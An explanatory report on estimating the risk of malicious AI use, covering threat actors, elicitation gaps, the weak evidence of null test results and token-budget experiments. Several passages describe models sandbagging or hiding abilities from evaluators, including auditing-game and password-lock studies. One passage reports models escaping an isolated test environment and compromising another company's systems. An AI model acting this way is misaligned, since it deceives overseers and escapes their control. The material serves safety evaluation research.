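# Uncertainty in assessing malicious use of AI: what models can do and who would misuse them

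## The two unknowns in judging the risk of misuse

Malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI), or misuse, is the deliberate use of an AI model by a person, group or state to cause harm. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI names several such harms among its systemic risks: attacks on computer systems, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation. It also lists loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people who run it, but that is a separate problem. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introductory blog post from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno points out that a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous because it may obey a malicious user. Models can also cause harm that no person intended. In July 2026, the AI company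 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. That incident is still evidence about what models can do.

A company has to estimate the risk of misuse before it releases a model, and a government has to estimate it before deciding whether to step in. The estimate depends on what the trained model can do and on who would try to do harm with it, and with what skill, money and purpose. Nobody knows either of these well. A test, for example, may miss an ability that the model has.

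Leading AI companies have built their safety frameworks mostly around what models can do. They set capability thresholds, levels at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back a release, and then test whether a model has crossed one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that capability is only the source of the risk. An analysis limited to capability can miss how attackers behave, whom they would target and how the harm would come about.

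### From a scenario to a number

Risk analysts usually break a risk into a scenario (what could happen), its likelihood, and the harm if it does happen. The scenario comes first because analysts can't put a number on a model's risk until they specify what might go wrong. For misuse, Murray and colleagues define each scenario by its attacker, target and method of attack. Using standard lists of each, they counted 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks alone, then dropped those that were implausible or out of line with past attacks, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence network. They acknowledge that this method favours familiar kinds of attack, and that AI may make unfamiliar ones possible.

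Once there is a scenario, four factors give its expected harm, which is the average harm per year over many imagined repetitions of the same year:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

Multiplying the first three factors gives the expected number of successful attacks a year. SaferAI, the organisation behind the Murray paper, uses the same four factors in its numerical models of cyberattack risk.

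The number of actors depends mostly on how many people want to cause this particular harm and would act on that wish, though a good enough model may lead people who had lacked the skill to try. The number of attempts per actor depends on both the attacker and the model. An attacker's budget and patience set a limit, and a model that takes over the slow parts of the work raises it. Murray and colleagues keep the number of actors and the attempts per actor separate because strengthening the incentive to attack and speeding up attacks are different effects of the same model.

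The chance of success also depends on the model, the person using it and the target's defences. An attempt usually involves several steps, all of which have to work, so its chance of success is the product of each step's chance given that the earlier steps worked. Suppose three easy steps each have a 0.9 chance and one hard step has a 0.01 chance. The whole attempt then has a chance of about 0.007. A model that made the three easy steps certain would raise this only to 0.01, while a model that raised the hard step to 0.5 would raise it to about 0.36, fifty times the starting value. So a model may do many things well and still add little risk if it doesn't help with the hard step.

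The harm from each successful attack depends mainly on the attacker's aim and the target, although a model may also increase it, for instance by helping a criminal extract a larger ransom. Attackers may not know in advance how much harm they will cause. NotPetya, malicious software that spread automatically between networks in 2017, did damage far beyond its original target.

No factor in the formula depends on the model alone. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, makes the same point in *Converging Risks* (2026) with a shorter formula from national security work. In that formula, risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat is intent times capability, where capability means everything the attacker can do, with or without AI. Because the terms multiply, a group poses no threat if it has no wish to do harm, however skilled it is, or no means of doing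 it. FAS warns against treating its formula as a law of nature, and the same caution applies to the four-factor formula. Attackers react to defences and the terms move together, so changing one term may change the others.

### What a model can do, and for whom

A trained model's capability is what it can do on a kind of task when someone uses it well, rather than what it does by default. Elicitation is the work of bringing out that capability, using methods such as better prompts, extra tools, further training, or more test-time compute (the computation a model uses while working on a task). The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance that better elicitation would reach. An attacker may have more time for elicitation than the testers had. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders can go on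 eliciting for years, and the developer cannot monitor them or withdraw the model.

A model's capability alone does not determine how much it helps a given person. That help is called uplift: the increase in what a person or group can achieve with a model over what they can achieve without it. CSIS compares uplift to adding rungs to a ladder that leads up to a gate, the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible. Attackers start with part of the ladder already built from their money, training, equipment and contacts. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it does not supply centrifuges, so a novice remains far below the gate. A state with its own nuclear scientists and industry may lack only the kind of rung a model can add. The analogy includes no measurements and is only an aid to thought, but it shows why claiming that a model gives large uplift is incomplete without specifying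 the user.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the existing risk from other tools and information. To find it, Murray and colleagues estimate the factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers with the model, and take the difference. For the first estimate they rely on base rates, which are how often a defined kind of event has happened in the past, per year or per actor. Marginal risk isn't always proportional to uplift. A model could give enormous uplift towards a harm that almost nobody wants to cause and add little risk, while a slight improvement used by thousands of fraudsters could add a good deal.

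### Who would try

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might use a model to cause harm, and intent is whether that actor wants to cause a given harm and would act on that desire. FAS includes states, militaries, intelligence agencies, criminal groups and terrorist organisations among the possible actors, and notes that their incentives and time horizons differ. These categories can overlap, since states work through proxies and private contractors, sometimes with ordinary commercial tools, so that they can deny involvement. Many of these actors are adaptive adversaries, meaning that they change their plans in response to defences and what they learn about them.

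A common scale for skill and resources has five operational capacity tiers, OC1 to OC5. RAND, an American research organisation, published it in a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft.

| Tier | Kind of operation | Typical attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic, with moderate effort or no fixed target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
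| OC3 | Organised crime and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading cyber institutions | Many leading state-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies; the top cyber-capable nations, which can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations | The most capable cyber institutions in the world, at full effort |

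The tiers rank operations more than groups. A capable gang falls into OC2 when it attacks at random and can rank higher when it concentrates on one victim. Actors within a tier can also differ. RAND put the disgruntled employee and the crime syndicate together in OC3 because defending against them takes a comparable investment. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the scale to the theft of AI companies' technical know-how. The experts they consulted rated some routes, such as exploiting employees who talk too freely, as highly feasible for all five tiers, so an operation in a low tier may still succeed. The scale sorts attackers by what they could bring to an operation, mainly against computer systems. It doesn't measure intent or count how many people in any tier want to cause a mass-casualty event.

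### Ignorance, chance and the two unknowns

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and better evidence can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, and it remains even when the odds are fully known. For example, someone who knows that a kind of attack works one time in ten still doesn't know whether the next one will work.

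What a model can do and who would misuse it are both largely epistemic unknowns, but evidence can reduce the first more than the second. A trained model stays the same while people study it, so testers can repeat a task many times, change the prompt, add a tool or train a copy further, and compare the results. This work is not easy, and Murray and colleagues note that intensive tests go out of date quickly as new models appear. Threat actors are harder to study because there are many of them, they hide, they gain and lose members, they change their minds, and they won't submit to testing. An investigator can talk to a few who were caught, but the rest may not resemble them.

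Mistakes about the model also affect more scenarios. If testers miss an ability, the estimated risk will be too low in every scenario that relies on their result, while a mistake about one extremist group's plans distorts only the scenarios that include that group. Testers might miss an ability because they put in too little effort, or because the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Murray and colleagues do not yet include this possibility in their calculations, but they expect it would outweigh every other parameter if they did.

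An invented example shows how the two unknowns combine. Suppose that either 1 or 100 people are willing to attempt some attack with a model's help, that each makes one attempt a year, and that an attempt succeeds with a chance of either 0.01 or 0.1. For simplicity, let the success chance stand for the model's capability, with the attackers' skill and the defences held constant. The expected number of successes a year is then:

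| | Success chance 0.01 | Success chance 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 willing actor | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 willing actors | 1 | 10 |

The highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest. If excellent testing established that the success chance was 0.1, the estimate could still be as low as 0.1 or as high as 10, a hundredfold range. If instead an intelligence service established that there were 100 willing actors, the estimate would be 1 or 10, a tenfold range. Learning the number of actors is more valuable in this example, but only because the invented range for actors is wider. If the success chance had ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, learning about capability would have mattered more. The example doesn't show which range is wider in the real world, and the answer may well differ between fraud and biological weapons.

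The same figures show how uplift differs from marginal risk. If an attacker's chance of success is 0.01 without the model and 0.1 with it, each attacker gets a tenfold uplift, no matter how many attackers there are. But the model adds 0.09 expected successes a year if there is one attacker and 9 if there are a hundred.

Chance adds further uncertainty. In the cell with 100 actors and a success chance of 0.01, the expected number of successes is one a year. If the attempts are independent, about 37 per cent of years will have no successes, another 37 per cent will have one, and 26 per cent will have two or more. One year without a success is therefore poor evidence that the expected number is below one, though it would all but rule out the cell where the expected number is ten.

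The table also treats the two unknowns as unrelated, though they probably aren't. Murray and colleagues say that one would expect more people to try an attack as its chance of success goes up, and that their method does not yet capture this link. If the four cells are equally likely, the average is about 2.8 successes a year. But if the low success chance attracts only one actor and the high chance attracts all hundred, only two cells remain possible, 0.01 and 10, and their average, again with equal weight, is about 5. In that case, testing the model would settle both unknowns, but an analyst who had estimated each one separately and multiplied the averages would have reported little more than half the expected number of successes.

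## Why failing to find a capability is weak evidence that it is absent

Tests can show that a trained model has a capability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model finds a serious software flaw during a test, it can find such flaws. If it finds none, it may lack the ability, or a better prompt, another tool or a longer run might have brought the ability out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that a success sets a lower bound on capability but a failure sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to check that they have elicited the model's best performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise calls current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

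A capability is hard to rule out partly because a tester would have to try so many things. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. Telling a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. A tester can show that a model possesses a capability with one good prompt, but would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that it doesn't. Attackers may also add tools or train the model further, so the tester would have to rule out success by those means too.

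A model's success in a test is also limited evidence. Testers seldom let a model attempt the real harm, so they set a safer or easier proxy task, and success proves only that the model can do the proxy. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model which answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real attacks aren't drawn from such a set. An expert tester's success also doesn't show that a novice could get the same help. Trials with volunteers are a more direct test of that.

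Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned the lower bound into a formula. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the most severe danger that the tests find as the estimate. In their model a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the true level is T, and r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at level u, then:

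chance that the estimate is y or lower = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T

With a sensitivity of 1 at every level and a true level of 5, the tests have a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing above level 4, and the estimate is on average about one level too low. If nobody has built tests for dangers above level 4, the sensitivity there is zero and the estimate never exceeds 4, even when a later model has reached 8. The single scale is a strong simplification, since a model may be good at chemistry and poor at planning. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that the sensitivities are hard to measure.

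### What a failed search does to the odds

Failing to find a capability is still some evidence that it is absent, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the test was to find the capability if it was there. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a model has some capability, and one round of testing has a 0.6 chance of finding it if it is there and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 50 have the capability, and testing finds it in 30 of them. Testing finds nothing in the other 70, but 20 of those have the capability too. So finding nothing in one round lowers the probability from 0.5 to 20/70, or about 0.29.

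If the model had succeeded, the probability that it has the capability would have risen to 1. Even if the test gave false positives for 1% of models without the capability, the probability would have risen to 0.98. The test is therefore much better at confirming the capability than at ruling it out.

The result depends heavily on both the test's detection rate and the analyst's starting probability. If the test would find the capability 95 per cent of the time, the probability that the model has it is 0.05 after one null result. If the test would find it only 10 per cent of the time, that probability is 0.47. An analyst who started at 0.9, perhaps because similar models have the capability, would still put the probability at 0.78 after a null result from the original test.

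Testers seldom know how often their searches find a capability that is present. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends measuring this rate by running the same search on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them, and without that figure nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a null result is. The measured rate will be too high, however, if the model under test holds back when it detects a test and the reference model doesn't.

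More testing helps if the new tests can find what the old ones missed. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a model has a capability, and each team that tests for it has a 0.4 chance of missing it if it is there. After one team finds nothing, the probability that the model has the capability is 0.29. If three teams search independently and all find nothing, the probability falls to 0.06, because the chance that all three would miss a capability that is there is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. But if the second and third teams miss whatever the first missed, their results add nothing and the probability stays at 0.29.

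Real teams probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the capability, if present, is beyond every method the teams know, and that otherwise each team has an independent 75 per cent chance of finding it. One team's overall chance is still 0.6, but repeated nulls now have a different effect:

| How the teams' misses are related | After one null | After three nulls | After very many nulls |
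| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.29 | 0.06 | Close to 0 |
| 20 per cent chance of a shared blind spot | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Wholly shared | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In the middle row, the fourth team is hardly worth hiring unless it works in a different way.

Separate organisations can easily miss the same capability because they may read the same papers, use the same public tasks and receive the same version of the model for the same few days. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each adjusted based on the last answer, as a single trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

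Fixed lists of prompts have a similar problem, because they often contain many variants of a few templates. The usual statistical correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a list of 520 prompts provides about as much information as 153 independent ones.

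Kaur does not conclude that such lists are useless. If 520 independent prompts draw no harmful response, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 174 prompts of that kind would draw one. This limits the rate of harmful responses to similar prompts, but not what a skilled person could get from the model by other means.

When a test finds no harmful capability, a better search gives stronger evidence of safety than a longer list of prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a search that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If this search fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one-ninth of what they were. Suppose instead that each prompt on a fixed list has a one in 1,000 chance of drawing harmful output from an unsafe model and a one in 2,000 chance from a safe one. About 4,400 prompts would have to produce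 no harmful output to lower the odds as much.

A model that is sandbagging could defeat even a varied set of tests. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) explains this formally in terms of which inputs an agent can tell apart. Someone who sees colour can pretend to be colour-blind by ignoring the difference between red and green, but a colour-blind person can't reliably pretend to see it. Similarly, a model that can make every distinction its evaluator makes can respond as if it made fewer. Adding another evaluator helps only if the new one can tell apart something that none of the others can. If the model imitates a weaker one exactly, no evaluator who looks only at behaviour can detect it. Mahran concludes that claiming from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability means assuming that the model is cooperating.

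The theorem covers exact imitation, and real models may imitate less exactly. Testers can also go beyond observing the model by training a copy of it and checking whether the copy's behaviour changes.

### When training can set an upper bound

The main argument that useful upper bounds are possible relies on fine-tuning. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how testers pick proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could cause the harm, then fine-tune a copy of the model on those tasks, for instance with human demonstrations. If the copy still fails, that supports an upper bound, provided that fine-tuning reliably brings out an ability that is there and that the model won't acquire the ability later while it is in use.

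There is some evidence that fine-tuning can recover hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then used fine-tuning to try to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks that called for long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, performance stayed lower no matter how many they used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, often worked without good demonstrations if the researchers could recognise a good answer and the model's starting attempts weren't too poor.

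Later work supports the finding for this kind of hiding. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models by adjusting their internal activity, without retraining them. But in all these experiments the researchers had hidden the ability themselves and knew what full recovery would look like. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that nobody can check whether recovery is complete for an ability that no one has yet seen. A model that came to hide an ability without anyone intending it might also hide it in a different way.

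Redwood Research breaks the claim that fine-tuning stops a model from holding back into narrower claims. A model that would hold back on the test must also hold back during training, or training will have nothing to correct. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for testing. If a model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test half, training won't correct it. Training must also penalise holding back, and the penalty must remove the behaviour.

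The bound can be wrong before training begins if the proxy tasks differ from the real one. A model might fail a set of hacking exercises because of their format, or fail tests of individual skills but combine those skills well enough to be useful. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which works through a cybersecurity example, treats the choice of proxy and the quality of elicitation as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. If the proxy is badly chosen, even excellent fine-tuning gives a tight bound on the wrong capability. The template also warns that evaluators under commercial pressure may have a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on.

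Training can fail to bring out an ability even when the model isn't scheming. Redwood Research worries more about these ordinary failures than about a model deliberately resisting its training. Demonstrations are expensive, and a few may not be enough. A model may also work best in ways that people don't, so teaching it to copy people could hold it back. And training may never converge on the ability. For example, a model that learned to pick up new skills over days might also be able to do so over a month, although nobody could train it directly on month-long tasks.

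Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but someone still has to judge the results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that it can also fail when a model underperforms so consistently that it never produces a good attempt to reward. The paper also found that training a model to stop refusing harmful requests was not enough to bring out the abilities it had been hiding.

Even an upper bound that holds on the day of the test can fail later, when somebody discovers a better method. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a new technique could reveal that a model was released without enough safeguards. Experiments have found gaps large enough to make this a practical concern. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results change. With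 an open-weight model, the developer has to allow for future methods before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers to consider the range of altered versions others might make, and treats ordinary tests of the released model as only a lower bound on the worst case.

OpenAI attempted such a worst-case estimate for its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Overall, the trained versions scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High capability threshold in both areas. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

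This is much stronger evidence than a test of the model as released, but it depends on assumptions about the attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The result is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with ten times the budget or with a method invented the following year.

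### Enough elicitation for which attacker

Some such assumption is unavoidable, because testers can always try something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines elicitation as looking for the score that a model would reach with about as much prompting, fine-tuning and computing as a motivated bad actor would use. It considers requiring more effort than any threat actor would make, but suggests that this would be too conservative, and it leaves open how much is enough. The European Commission's code of practice similarly requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

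Barnett and Thiergart qualify their argument by accepting that evaluators could, in principle, assess a current model's misuse risk if they were better than attackers at finding its dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. They lose these advantages if attackers steal the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think present-day evaluations very probably fall short of this standard, either because they miss important kinds of attack or because they elicit too little of what the model can do.

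Evaluators can meet this standard more easily for some attackers than for others. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team probably has more people than all the terrorists it represents, and more skill per person. It couldn't stand in for everyone who experiments with an open-weight model, but if those people publish a better method, the team can read about it as soon as a terrorist can. A state intelligence service, by contrast, may have expertise that the evaluators lack, and because its abilities are secret, they can't easily tell whether they have matched it. RAND's operational capacity tiers give only rough guidance, since a group that is good at breaking into networks may be poor at training models.

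Evaluators assessing misuse don't have to find everything a model can do, because an ability that no human attacker can bring out adds nothing to the risk of misuse (though it could matter a great deal if the model acted on its own). But evaluators still need to consider whether a model that holds back in tests would also hold back for an attacker, whose requests may look nothing like a test.

How hard an attacker would try to elicit a capability depends on intent as well as means. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a sophisticated group might not bother with heavy elicitation if the model is no better than its own staff, since the group could pursue its aims without the model. It would have more reason to try if the model could do something new, or could do familiar work so cheaply that attacks became possible on a much larger scale.

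Suppose a model completes the hard step of an attack in 1% of tries after testers spend $10,000 on elicitation, and in 50% after they spend $1 million. Testers can measure both rates without knowing anything about attackers, but using the second rate in a risk estimate makes the chance of success fifty times higher. To choose between them, an analyst has to judge whether anyone who wants to cause this harm has a million dollars and would spend it on the model.

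## Elicitation experiments: how much a model test can miss

Researchers can measure part of the elicitation gap by testing a model with ordinary effort, then with extra effort, and comparing the scores. The simplest way to add effort is to let the model work longer.

### What a larger budget brings out

To keep tests affordable, evaluators normally limit a model's test-time compute, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Until late 2025 this limit seldom mattered much, because models lost track of long tasks and extra tokens improved results little. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that this had changed.

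AISI and the security company Irregular each gave models much larger budgets on private sets of hacking exercises. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the record of earlier work so that the model could keep going. Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

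Each doubling of AISI's token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. The budget doubles between four and five times over that range, so each doubling adds a little over five points, and adding five more would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI made enough runs to show that the success rate rose with the budget, but too few to estimate the rates precisely. It also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the software around it.

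In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether hacking was a special case by running six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in other fields. They raised the token limit, automatically condensed the model's earlier work and let it submit further answers. In half the runs, they told the model how each answer had scored.

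| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

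The results behind the two large averages differ widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. The software gains look small partly because testers already use large token budgets for software. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, starts at 1 million tokens for software and reports that performance rises by about 25 per cent by 10 million.

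HealthBench is the clearest case in which a longer run did not help. All six models' scores stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the researchers allowed more than 600 times as many. AISI argues that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and that a medical question gives it little to check against. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the models may have lacked the knowledge, but that the automatic grader or the agent software could also have held the scores down.

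HealthBench results did improve when McFadyen and colleagues split the same token budget between ten separate attempts and counted the best one. The share of questions on which a model passed a fixed mark rose from 50 to 78 per cent. A user would get that benefit only by recognising the best answer. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so scores fell when the researchers counted only the first or last answer. A small pilot suggested that another model could help choose the best answer, at least on some benchmarks.

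### A moving estimate of the frontier

The token budget also changes estimates of how long a task models can handle. AISI uses an 80 per cent time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. On AISI's hacking exercises, the horizon of the most capable models was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

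A fixed token budget limits models most on long tasks, which need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 78 of its own tasks with the time a person would take, and did the same for 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. In both sets, the tokens needed grew roughly in line with human time, or somewhat more slowly. AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which it thinks would take an expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

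The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. When AISI wrote *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its longest exercise took 12 hours and only six took eight or more. AISI also said then that success rates without the token cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon. If the exercises haven't changed much since, 14 hours is longer than any of them. The evidence that the small token budget led to a considerable underestimate is much stronger than the evidence for the exact multiple.

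The apparent speed of progress also depends on the token budget. For models from the past year, AISI's trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. But they did worse than their predecessors on between 10 and 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set.

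Nobody has yet found a token budget at which hacking performance generally stops rising. All ten models that AISI ran on its short exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems (models with software that lets them act step by step) on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but past a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens produced a smaller gain than the one before. This gives some reason to expect performance to level off, though not at the budgets that testers commonly use.

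### Money in place of skill

Using a larger token budget takes little skill or effort. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods that require no knowledge of hacking, and they didn't tailor their agent software to each benchmark. An attacker who already had such software running could raise the token limit and pay for the extra tokens.

In AISI's tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. At Irregular, a few of the hardest exercises cost close to $100 per attempt. Irregular recommends looking at the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. For example, a model might never complete a task within 10 million tokens, at $2 an attempt, but complete it one time in ten within 50 million, at $10 an attempt. The longer attempts would cost $100 per success on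 average, while a test with a 10-million-token limit would give the model a score of zero however many attempts it included.

For some tasks, attackers can use money in place of skill. An analyst who assumes that amateurs will get only a model's default performance may underestimate their chance of success, especially if those amateurs can afford to spend hundreds of dollars on a single task. AISI expects falling token prices to put such budgets within reach of more people, which would raise the risk from a model even if the model itself doesn't change.

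Money buys only part of what an attack requires. AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, the model started with access to them, and the software indicated when it had succeeded. On a live network, failed attempts may alert the defenders. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought this many tries might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter one who was trying to stay unseen. Paying for more tokens also doesn't make a model answer a request it has refused or help the attacker avoid arrest.

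Feedback also affects how much a model gains from giving further answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each one was right, and only 9 when they didn't. A hacker often finds out within seconds whether code works, but someone doing laboratory work may wait days for an ambiguous result. AISI expects weaker gains where feedback is slow or noisy, so these results are poor grounds for assuming that money can replace a biologist's skill.

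There is also some evidence that larger budgets help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that they raised success on a set of offensive exercises but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive set. The comparison covers only one benchmark of each kind, so the difference may come from the particular exercises.

### Models with a known hidden ability

In all these budget experiments, nobody knew how much ability was left to find. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided that problem in their password experiments because they had hidden the ability themselves, but the people trying to recover it knew it was there.

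*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* removed that advantage. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability on at least one test. A second team had to identify the models that were hiding abilities, without knowing how many there were. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' work, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity, and classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models. It also said it was confident that only one of the five was fit for release, and that model was hiding ability on most of the tests.

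Prompting caused much of the difficulty. The investigators expected a good prompt to produce a much larger score increase in a model that was holding back than in an honest one. But the scores of some honest models rose further than the score of one model that was holding back, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. The investigators never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one.

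Training worked far better. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the investigators could train each model on a single correct example of a task. This recovered the full hidden performance of the model that held back on a wide range of tasks, and they identified it. The other hiding model held back only on hacking exercises, and the investigators ran out of time before training it on those. Their final answers classified two of the five models correctly. After the contest, the researchers trained the second hiding model on one hacking example, and its score rose by about 35 points.

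False positives arose partly because honest models also have abilities that ordinary tests don't bring out. Training on one example raised an honest model's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points. The effect was even larger in noughts and crosses, where the opponent always made the same moves, so a model that learned one winning game could win nearly every time. The team that built the models had given some of them odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off the detector of deceptive internal activity. The investigators also misjudged an honest model that was a copy of the weak model they had for comparison, altered only to look larger. They expected more from a model of that size and put the chance that it was holding back at 95 per cent.

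A misuse assessment may not need to settle whether a model was holding back. If one example raises the model's score by 35 points, an attacker with the same access could get those points too, whatever the reason for the low starting score. In the hacking case, the unlocked ability accounted for only about 13 points, so training made the model better than its makers had known it to be. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* accordingly recommends that developers focus on bringing out full performance and leave detecting sandbagging to further research.

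However, the example has to come from the right task. The model that underperformed on many tasks usually recovered on the others after training on one. There was almost no such transfer in the model that underperformed only on hacking. A developer who trained a model on harmless science questions could therefore miss a hidden hacking ability.

According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also found that training on a few examples recovers hidden abilities. It reported some success with training a model to stop refusing requests, which didn't work in the later contest. One likely reason is that earlier researchers often used training material much closer to the tests. The contest had only one team of investigators, and both models with hidden abilities came from the same original model, so it can't give a general detection rate.

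### A worst-case test before an open release

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, and also asked whether its release would add much to what people could already get. They compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3.

In biology, the specially trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model. Without web browsing, though, at least one other open-weight model matched or came close to the ordinary gpt-oss on most tests. The other open-weight models had received no comparable training, so the study probably overstated the trained version's lead over them.

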